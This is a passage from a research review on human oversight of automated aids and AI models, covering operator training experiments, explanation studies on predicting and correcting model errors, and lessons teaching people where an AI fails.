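| New, similar type | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Control panel failure | 12.4 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The results of the first test were in the expected direction, but the differences between the groups did not vary reliably with the type of fault. On their first attempt at diagnosis, people with procedures misdiagnosed 14.2 per cent of faults and people with system training 17.2 per cent, which was not a reliable difference either. With ten people in one group and seven in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Everyone also had a guide to the faults during the test, which may have made up for some of what their course had left out.

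The courses did have different effects on speed. People who had learned procedures averaged 92 seconds to identify a fault in the first test and 131 seconds eight months later. Those who had learned how the system worked averaged 109 and 113 seconds. Understanding the system seems to have helped people retain their skill at diagnosis, though it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

It may also have taken attention away from other duties. Operators had to record the level of the oxygen tank every three minutes, a task that a score for fault-finding alone would not measure. During control panel failures, people with system training missed 31.0 per cent of these recordings, compared with 8.8 per cent for people with procedures.

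### Drill against attention training

*Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, 2010) used CAMS to compare three courses of equal length that differed in how students practised. Forty students each completed one course and took tests straight afterwards, two weeks later and six weeks later. In the drill course, students memorised the steps for each of five faults and then practised each fault five times. In *emphasis shift training*, students practised each fault three times and alternated between controlling the system and finding the fault. The third course combined emphasis shift training with *situation awareness training*, in which the instructor froze the simulation, asked what state a variable was in, what that meant and what to do next, and then discussed the answers.

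Averaged over the three tests, the variables were outside their normal range for these percentages of the time:

| Course | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| Emphasis shift | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Emphasis shift with situation awareness | 10.8 | 10.1 |

Compared with drill, the combined course was 1.1 points better on new faults and 2.9 points worse on practised ones. The difference between the two courses depended reliably on whether the fault was new. Diagnosis followed the same pattern, which was statistically significant for speed but, for accuracy, met only a looser standard that Burkolter and colleagues had adopted because their groups were small.

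The combined group's disadvantage on practised faults was largest straight after training, when it had variables out of range 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the drill group. Six weeks later the figures were 9.8 and 8.6 per cent. Over the same period, the combined group's advantage on new faults grew from 0.4 to 1.8 points. An employer who tested trainees only on the last day of the course, and only on practised faults, would therefore have seen drill at its best. However, the tests used different faults and scores varied widely within each group, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

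Emphasis shift training alone had the lowest averages for both new and practised faults. The differences between courses were not reliable overall, so this doesn't show that it is the best method, but it is a reason to doubt that handling new faults better must mean handling practised ones worse. The combined course may have done worse partly because its students practised each fault three times instead of five.

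It is also unclear why the combined course helped with new faults. Burkolter and colleagues tested situation awareness by freezing the simulation and asking whether a variable was in range and how it would change over the next ten seconds. The group that had practised answering questions about the state of the system did no better on this test than the others, so any benefit for diagnosis came without a measurable gain in situation awareness.

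### Diagnosis and control over time

Because every course in both CAMS experiments included practice at finding faults and at controlling the system, neither experiment can show whether practice at one job improves the other. But the researchers scored the two jobs separately, so the results can show whether the scores changed together.

Skill at controlling the system and skill at diagnosing faults did not change together over time. In Burkolter and colleagues' study, students controlled the system best at two weeks, when their diagnosis was slowest and least accurate. The faults differed from test to test, and some may have been hard to identify but easy to keep under control. Sauer and colleagues used the same procedure in both of their tests. Their participants let variables drift out of safe limits 5.2 per cent of the time in the first test and 3.0 per cent after eight months without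 practice. Wrong first diagnoses rose from 13.1 to 18.2 per cent, but this rise was not reliable.

These are changes in group averages, so the people who diagnosed best may still have been the best at control. Control improved mostly on the control panel failures, which nobody could repair. To handle them, operators had to know what else would change the temperature or pressure, and they could use that knowledge even if they could not identify the failed part.

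## Explanation experiments on predicting an AI's output and catching its mistakes

The plant experiments compared ways of training operators. Explanation experiments instead change what a system shows people, for example by displaying the calculation behind each answer. In one large set of these experiments, a display that helped people predict a model's output left them worse at correcting one of its large mistakes. If a single understanding of the system supported every oversight task, the display should have helped with both.

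### Pricing apartments with a formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression model, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. One version used only two features:

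predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

In the first experiment, some people saw the formula with its numbers (a *clear* model) and others saw only the price it produced (a *black box*). The formula came in two lengths, which made four groups, and a fifth group worked without a model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. Both formulas gave the same rounded price for every test apartment but one, so the four groups differed only in how the model appeared on the screen.

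Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. In the test, they first guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation). Then they saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

Ten of the test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which exposed a weakness in the formula: it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the short formula predicts 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. The researchers invented that apartment, so it has no true price, but people who worked without a model gave lower estimates than people who had one. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the short formula predicted $1,190,000.

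The researchers measured how well people corrected these mistakes by the distance between each person's estimate and the model's. This measure combines noticing an error, deciding whether to rely on the model, and correcting the estimate. Someone who thought three bathrooms was odd but deferred to the model would get the same score as someone who never noticed.

### Easier to predict, harder to correct

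People who saw the short formula predicted the model best. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups' in the first experiment and about 1.0 smaller in the second. People who saw the long formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Showing the calculation helped only when it was short enough for people to do themselves.

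Getting better at predicting the model's output did not lead people to rely on it more appropriately. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price. But people who saw the short formula stayed no closer to that price than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

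The table shows the results for the three-bathroom apartment. The last column, also calculated from the test statistics, gives the difference in standard deviations between people who saw a formula and people who didn't.

| Experiment | People | What was different | How much less people corrected a clear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | 0.34 |
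| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | People did not guess the model's output, and half saw a warning | 0.37 without the warning, none with it |

These effects are modest. In the first experiment, the difference was about $37,000 on an apartment the model priced at $1.5 million. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it in three experiments and did not find in any of them that people strayed reliably less from a clear model's predictions, although in the first two, people who saw a formula were further from the true price.

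A general increase in trust doesn't explain why people corrected clear models less. If it did, people should have stayed closer to those models on ordinary apartments too. But on those apartments, the group that saw the long formula strayed further from its predictions than the other groups did.

The fourth experiment gives the clearest comparison because it used only the two-feature model. Showing people that model's formula had made it much easier to predict in the first two experiments, but in the fourth, when people got no warning, those who saw the formula corrected the model's inflated apartment price less than those who didn't.

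### Why seeing the formula might hide a mistake

After the first three experiments, the researchers had two possible explanations. One was *information overload*, meaning that people busy with the numbers in the formula might not notice the apartment's strange layout. The other was *anchoring*, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. People who could see the formula predicted that the model would give the three-bathroom apartment a very high price, and that prediction was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People with a black box predicted a lower price because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this poor prediction may have protected them from the model's mistake by keeping their own estimates lower.

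Both explanations fit the third experiment, in which seeing the formula did no detectable harm. People in that experiment had estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed, so they had already looked at the odd apartment without a formula beside it. When they made their final estimate, the number on the screen was their own earlier price.

The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's output. The harm remained, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the overload explanation by showing half the participants a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. With the message, people who saw the formula corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment as much as people who didn't. For a second invented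 apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference between the groups seems to have shrunk by only about half, from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16. The remaining difference was not statistically reliable, but that is only weak evidence that it had disappeared.

People corrected the price more when a message drew their attention to the layout. This doesn't show that they had missed the layout because they had too much information, since the experiment never varied how much information the formula contained, and the short formula has only three numbers.

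People may instead have started to price apartments the way the model did. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's. Those who had seen the short formula with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did. The researchers suspected that these people had absorbed the formula's values for a bathroom and a square foot. Someone who has learned to add $350,000 for each bathroom has no independent standard for judging whether $1.5 million is wrong. A message asking them to think again about the bathrooms would help in that case too, so the fourth experiment can't distinguish this possibility from overload.

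The formula did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They noticed the large value it gave to bathrooms and used this to work out which apartments the model would overprice, which is failure anticipation. They had time to study the formula and were looking for weaknesses, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Photographs or ingredients

In the fat-content experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the results for two styles of explanation depended on the task. One style showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw each style on 12 meals. The AI was simulated and was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

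The analysis covers 183 people who predicted the AI's decisions and 65 people in a separate experiment who made their own decisions with its advice and explanations.

| Measure | Predicting the AI: photographs | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: photographs | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
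| People who preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People predicting the AI's output preferred and trusted the photographs more, while people making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredients more. Accuracy did not match these preferences. The two styles tied for prediction, at 64 per cent correct overall, but photographs were better when people had to overrule a mistaken AI. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and photographs of fries beside the picture of churros made the mistake obvious.

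When the AI was right, people gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time with photographs and 81 per cent with ingredients, a difference that could easily be chance, so photographs did not simply make people more suspicious. If overruling a wrong AI counts as a hit and overruling a right one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 1.1 for photographs and 0.8 for ingredients.

How accurately people predicted the AI gave designers no reason to prefer either style of explanation. The people who did this proxy task preferred photographs, which were also better for catching errors. People who did the actual task, making their own decisions, preferred the other style, so relying on their preferences would have led to the worse choice.

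The tie is less informative because the prediction scores were low, and a task that people do badly may not reveal a real difference between two explanations. Participants in that experiment saw each meal's true fat content, so they could have scored about 75 per cent by assuming that the AI was always right, but they averaged 64 per cent.

Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people make their own decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, so the group resembled the people in the prediction experiment more than those who had done the same task silently. The researchers suggested that talking had forced participants to study the explanations, as predicting the AI does. That is plausible, but eight out of 11 could easily be chance. The people who thought aloud were also mostly graduate students, while the online participants came from a general pool of paid workers.

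### Designs and individuals

Both sets of experiments show that a display that helps people with one oversight task may not help them with another, and in the apartment experiments it made them worse at the other task. The experiments compared displays rather than individual people, so they do not show that people who are good at predicting a model are bad at catching its mistakes.

In their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well the same people predicted a model's output and corrected its mistakes. They compared only the groups, but their data could also show whether better predictors within each group corrected more. Careful people might do both tasks well, but if anchoring matters, people who correctly predicted the model's price of $1.5 million might have been more inclined to accept it.

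### Forward simulation as a minimum test

Researchers continue to use forward simulation despite these results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend it as a minimum requirement for explanations. They accept that predicting an AI well doesn't guarantee good decisions with its help. But they think an explanation is unlikely to improve real decisions if it doesn't help people predict the AI in a simple setting where they have no other knowledge to draw on.

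Their own experiment was of this kind. Two hundred people looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. A line with an added peak belonged to class A and a line with an added valley to class B, but random peaks and valleys of about the same size hid the added one. A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had used. The band covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right part, depending on which of four groups a person was in. After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision on another 20 without feedback.

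| Share of the right part that the band covered | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. At 85 per cent, the experiment did not detect a loss compared with a fully correct band, but it could not rule out a substantial one. At 70 and 55 per cent, people reliably did worse than with a fully correct band, and no one in those two groups got more than three quarters of the lines right. Yet about 40 per cent of people in each of these groups said that they understood how the AI worked. That supports testing people's predictions instead of asking them whether they understand.

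Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the AI's rule, so this ability can be compared with predicting the AI's decisions in the same people. Among the 51 people with a fully correct band, 14 described the rule correctly, and 12 of those 14 predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's decisions. Only 11 of the other 37 predicted as well. The correlation between describing the rule and predicting well was about 0.5. But those 11 were almost half of the good predictors, so an examiner who tested only prediction would credit many people with an understanding that they could not put into words. Some of them may have known more than they wrote down, because the pattern is hard to describe.

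The simulated AI never made a mistake, so Baer and colleagues could not test whether people who predicted it well would also have caught its errors. The apartment experiments give some evidence on whether forward simulation works as a minimum test. The long visible formula's output was the hardest to predict, and people who saw that formula also made the least accurate price estimates on ordinary apartments. A designer who tested only forward simulation would have been right to reject it. The short formula would have passed easily, and the designer would have found the harm only by also testing people on an odd apartment.

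The meal experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that predicting an AI's output is a minimum requirement for catching its mistakes. Photographs helped people overrule a mistaken AI more than ingredients did, but didn't help them predict its output any better. People know what churros look like, so they can recognise a mistake without being able to predict the AI's decision. The argument for using prediction as a minimum test is therefore strongest where people have only the explanation to rely on. It is weaker for doctors or programmers who can judge the output from their own knowledge, and people usually want such experts as overseers.

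### Two ways of testing prediction

How researchers run a prediction test also affects which explanation does best. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to make these tests fairer. They tested people on cases other than the ones explained to them, so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. They then compared the results with how well the same people had predicted without explanations. They required an answer for every case. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that people could not do well by working out the true answer and assuming the model would agree. The meal experiment did not balance its cases in this way.

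Hase and Bansal gave 32 undergraduates five kinds of explanation for models that classified film reviews or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides forward simulation, they tested *counterfactual simulation*, in which people see the model's answer for one input and predict its answer for an altered version. Showing people a similar known case raised their accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.6 points on the forward test. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and the study included many comparisons, so this is only weak evidence that the explanation helped one kind of prediction more than the other.

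A larger experiment has since compared explanations on both tests. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict what a neural network would decide about wines or mushrooms. One group saw weights, which show how much each attribute counts, another saw a decision tree of if-then rules, and a third saw a mixture. In the counterfactual test, people had to change one attribute so that the network would give the opposite answer.

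With the explanation on the screen, people given rules correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the network's decisions about mushrooms, and people given weights predicted 65.6 per cent. On the counterfactual test, the researchers found no reliable difference between the explanations for mushrooms, but for wine, people given weights got 43.6 per cent correct and people given rules got 26.8 per cent. Rules helped mainly while people could see them. Without the rules on the screen, people who had learned from them predicted 63.9 per cent of decisions for both wines and mushrooms.

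An overseer who has to predict a system's behaviour from memory therefore needs a different test from one who can consult an explanation each time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that prediction scores did not rank explanations consistently even for prediction. This is a reason to expect problems when using those scores to choose explanations for catching the network's errors, though the study did not test whether people could catch them.

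### Defining a good decision

The opposing view is that researchers should stop relying on measures of understanding and test the decision that matters. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) sets out what such a test requires. A *decision problem* has an uncertain fact, some information about it, a set of possible actions and a *scoring rule* that gives the value of each action for each way the fact could turn out. Researchers can say that people decided badly only if participants had enough information for a perfect reasoner to find the best action. The paper reviews 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The studies dated from 2018 to 2021, so the figure may not describe later work.

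The apartment experiments fall short of this standard. Within each experiment, participants received the same payment regardless of accuracy. None of the ten practice apartments in the first two experiments had one bedroom and more than one bathroom, so even a perfect reasoner could not have learned from them how badly the model would overprice such a layout. Participants had to rely on what they already knew about apartments. This weakens any claim that they should have caught the mistake. It weakens the comparison between displays less, because participants were randomly assigned to see the formula or not, and all of them lacked the same information.

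The scoring rule can also change which explanation is better. With photographs, people answered correctly 78 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. With ingredients, the figures were 81 and 48. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, photographs give a team accuracy of about 74 per cent, against 73 for ingredients. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, ingredients would lead by 79 to 77, because there would be few errors to catch. But if accepting a wrong answer from this AI counted as ten times as bad as overruling a right one, photographs would be better again. The three-point difference between 78 and 81 may be chance, so these calculations illustrate the argument but don't settle which style to use.

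Hullman takes the argument further in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, about a paper with Guo and Ustun. Most explanations are calculated from the model's output and an input the person can already see, so they give a perfect reasoner who understands the problem no new information about the right answer. They can still help real people by leading them to use something in the input they would otherwise have missed. Hullman and her co-authors propose working out how much a person could gain from using the input fully before testing an explanation. If the possible gain is very small, a null result can't show whether the explanation is useful.

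The red message in the apartment experiment helped in the way Hullman describes. The numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen, but people corrected the model's price more when the message drew attention to these numbers. The formula was also on the screen, but it contained no information about whether a third bathroom was worth $350,000.

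## Training studies that teach people where an AI fails

The red message in the apartment experiment appeared beside an apartment that the researchers already knew the formula would misprice. Overseers usually have to recognise such cases without a message, so several research groups have tried to teach people in advance which kinds of case an AI gets wrong. If the training works, people should at least get better at anticipating the AI's failures. They will make better decisions with the AI's help only if what they learned carries over to deciding when to rely on it.

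### Turning a model's errors into lessons

Researchers usually run a model on cases with known answers and look for groups of cases where it often errs. They then describe each group in words, teach the descriptions to people, and test those people.

A group is worth teaching only if it contains enough of the model's errors and not too many of its correct answers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define a measure for each requirement:

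coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

In an invented example, the library's coding agent has written 200 functions, 40 of them faulty. The programmer sorts them into overlapping groups.

| Group | Faulty | Sound | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with more than one condition | 32 | 88 | 80% | 0.36 |
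| Calculations with dates | 12 | 18 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Free periods before a charge starts | 4 | 1 | 10% | 4.00 |

A warning about rules with several conditions would cover most of the errors but also make people distrust 88 sound functions. A warning about free periods would nearly always be right but would miss 36 of the 40 errors. Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a lower threshold may make sense where errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

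Sorting thousands of cases by hand is slow, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search. They first recorded how well people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. Their program then converted each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases had similar numbers, and searched for clusters where people would do better if they always used the AI's answer or always ignored it. These clusters differ somewhat from groups where the AI often fails, because people should learn to use the AI even on those cases if they do worse alone.

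A language model then described each cluster using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. One cluster contained pictures of highways at night without cars. The first description didn't mention the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program searched for examples that the description wrongly matched, found a busy city street at night, and asked the language model to try again. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway.

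For each cluster, a learner tried one case with the AI's answer available and found out whether she and the AI were each right. She then saw the cluster's description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on cases like these, and more examples. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people from an online pool in each group. In one task, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam-style questions from a collection called MMLU. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave them an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each question. Everyone, trained or not, first read a short summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

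| Percentage of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the AI, no lessons, recommendations on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with the AI, after lessons, recommendations on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons raised team accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a gain that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Trained people also chose the AI's answer more often, for 25.5 per cent of images instead of 16.5, and spent about two seconds less on each image.

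Some of this gain may have come from practice with the AI rather than from the content of the lessons. Another group practised on examples with feedback but without descriptions, and a different program chose its examples. That group got 80.4 per cent right, which was not reliably better than people without lessons. The two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions added anything to practice with feedback, although Mozannar and colleagues concluded that familiarity with the task could not fully explain the gain.

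Showing the recommendation beside each image did not help people who had already had the lessons. They used the AI's answer for two thirds of the images, and their accuracy was close to the AI's. They apparently followed the recommendations without getting better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no detectable difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four, so a useful benefit remains possible. Mozannar and colleagues suggested two reasons. GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it could not determine the right answer, so people without lessons already had a warning. People were also much worse than GPT-3.5 at the questions. Someone who would get 53 per cent right alone would do worse by overriding a model that is right two thirds of the time, even though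 the model errs often enough to make the group of questions worth teaching.

On the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate overall. If they were good at different images, people could benefit from learning when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

### Anticipating failures on the same exam questions

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons about GPT-3.5 had worked and that team accuracy was the wrong measure of their effect. A person may recognise that the model will probably fail on a question but accept its answer anyway because she has no better one. They therefore reused the questions and descriptions from the 2023 experiment but asked only whether people would use the AI for each question, would not, or were uncertain.

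Twenty people answered 20 questions, took the lessons, and answered the same questions again in a new order. Eighteen of them scored higher the second time (p = 0.0009). The reported effect size, a Cohen's d of 0.88, is large by the usual convention. The p-value implies that this d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, so it measures how consistently people improved more than how much. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11. After the lessons, at least one person was still right only a quarter of the time.

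The average hides large differences between subjects. The table gives the share of correct responses for some of them.

| Subject of the question | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
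| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |

People improved on nine subjects, eight of them named in the descriptions, and got worse on four that were not. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions too broadly. One lesson was that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology questions, for example, and people seem to have put moral scenarios in the same category. Before the lessons they expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions they saw, and afterwards on only three. A lesson that GPT-3.5 struggles with quantitative calculation seems to have made people too suspicious of it on statistics and machine learning. To use such a lesson, people have to remember the description and judge correctly whether a new case fits it.

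The last row of the table raises a problem with the scoring. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely. The right response to these was apparently "uncertain", since the lessons gave no guidance on them. Nobody could have known this before the lessons, and the score was zero. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, the rise from 0 to 0.63 would by itself add about 16 points to the average score, which is roughly the whole gain.

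The other questions have a related weakness. Stringham and colleagues' description of the test indicates that answers were marked correct if they matched the teaching. A person who rightly expected GPT-3.5 to solve a particular algebra problem could have lost the point because the lesson advised against using the model for mathematics. The test therefore partly measures whether people learned the guidance, which is easier than predicting the model's failures.

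The study also had no untrained group to show how much people improve simply from seeing the questions twice. Stringham and colleagues first tried to recruit online workers, but many of those in the pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. They instead recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may learn such lessons more easily than the online workers in the 2023 experiment.

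The same descriptions apparently improved failure anticipation in the 2025 study but not team accuracy in the 2023 study, which suggests that better anticipation need not lead to better decisions. However, the 2023 study compared trained people with untrained people, while the 2025 study compared people with themselves. The decisions also differed, because people in the 2023 study saw GPT-3.5's answer and explanation before they chose. They could judge the answer itself, so they had less need to anticipate whether it would be wrong. To show that the skill doesn't carry over, researchers would need to test the same trained and untrained people on both tasks.

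There is a little evidence that people who can describe an AI's weaknesses also perform better when working with it. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier version of the lessons in which learners had to work out for themselves what the cases in each group had in common. Only half of them described the groups accurately, and these people performed significantly better than the rest. Understanding the AI's weaknesses may have helped them, or more careful people may do both tasks better.

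### Training people to predict failures or to predict answers

Practice at forward simulation might help with failure anticipation, and vice versa. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, trained people in each. Their system answered questions about photographs, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?" It had predictable quirks. It often used only the first few words of a question, and it tended to answer "white" when asked about a colour.

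The study involved 280 online workers. Each saw one question paired with 100 photographs and either predicted whether the system would answer correctly or chose the exact answer it would give. Some received feedback after each of the first 50 photographs. The researchers then tested everyone on the other 50 without feedback.

| Percentage of correct predictions | No feedback | After feedback | A simple strategy |
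|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system would be right | 62.7 | 75.8 | 58.3 (always expect it to be right) |
| The system's exact answer | 21.3 | 51.1 | 31.4 (always choose its usual answer to that question) |

Because the study had groups without feedback, it gives better evidence than Stringham and colleagues' experiment that people can learn to anticipate a system's failures. The photographs in the test were also new, so people had not simply memorised the results. People who learned to predict exact answers did about 20 points better than someone who always chose the system's usual answer, so they had learned something about how its answers depended on the picture. With counting, people realised that the system couldn't count in detail and was going by the general look of the scene.

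Three kinds of explanation, including maps showing which parts of the picture the system had used, made no reliable difference to either kind of prediction. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

Feedback helped more with exact answers, but this doesn't mean they are easier to learn. People without feedback had far more room to improve there, because they didn't know which of the system's 1,000 possible answers it tended to use. The photographs also differed. For exact answers, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, so many questions made no sense for the picture.

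Each worker did only one of the tasks, so the study can't show whether practice at one helps with the other. Some skill at predicting exact answers should carry over to predicting failures. Someone who knows that the system nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?", and can see rain in the photograph, can work out that it will be wrong. But someone who learns that the system often fails on pictures of rain still doesn't know what it will answer to a question about the time of day. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left to later work the question of whether people who predict a system better also work better with it.

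### Letting an aid fail during training

People can learn where a system fails by experiencing its failures as well as from descriptions. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students worked on a version of the spacecraft simulation that Sauer and colleagues had used. An automated aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault, named the cause and recommended a repair.

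The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to check it. During this training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults but diagnosed the other eight correctly. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

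| Behaviour in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

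Training increased checking only for the kind of failure the students had experienced. Those who had experienced missed alarms checked the plant more often when the aid showed no alarm, but did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the plant more often when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people learn to trust each function of an aid separately, and that training should include failures of every function.

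Experience of missed alarms did not protect students against wrong advice. In both groups, about three quarters ordered the repair that the aid wrongly recommended. Most of those who followed the advice had not looked at all the readings they needed to disprove it, but about a fifth had and followed it anyway. More checking would not have been enough for that fifth, who had trouble with diagnosis or with deciding to overrule the aid. Practice at watching for missed alarms doesn't address either problem.

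The training helped a great deal the first time the aid failed to raise an alarm. By the second missed alarm the groups were almost equal, probably because the untrained students had learned from the first. The training is therefore useful because it means people don't have to learn from a real accident. However, the groups were very small (18 per cent is two students out of eleven). Bahner and colleagues also scored only whether students noticed the fault in time, not how well they then diagnosed and repaired it without the aid, so the experiment gives no evidence that the training improved correction.

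Students who checked the diagnoses closely were no more likely than others to watch the plant closely, and those who missed a silent fault were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. This fits with the two tasks relying on separate skills or habits. But with 23 people, two missed alarms and a single wrong diagnosis, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real connection.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on overreliance, concludes that experts and novices miss faults and follow wrong advice when decision aids are imperfect, and that training or instructions cannot prevent this. The experiment with missed alarms supports that conclusion for wrong advice. The conclusion seems too strong for missed faults, unless "prevent" means eliminating the errors, because the same warning had much more effect when students had also seen the aid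 fail.

### When the model changes

The training experiments described here all tested people on the system they had learned about, so they do not show whether the lessons still hold when an employer replaces one model with another. Stringham and colleagues found errors that suggest the lessons may not hold. They examined school mathematics problems that called for 49 skills. By their threshold, GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems worth teaching people about, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had one, which covered 11.2 per cent of its errors. Someone who had learned the five lessons about GPT-3.5 would therefore distrust GPT-4o on at least four kinds of problem that no longer met the threshold.

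Trainers would have to find the new model's failures quickly, so researchers want to automate the search. Stringham and colleagues tested how well automatic methods could recover groups of problems already known to be error-prone. Another language model rated how well each description matched its group, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged at most 3.25 on any set of problems. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important, and some were misleading. Giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common worked better, with averages close to 4 on several sets. The weak descriptions may help explain why the lessons about GPT-3.5 did not raise team accuracy, since people can learn a lesson well and still make poor decisions if it describes the wrong cases.

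## Studies that test the same people on several checks of an AI's work

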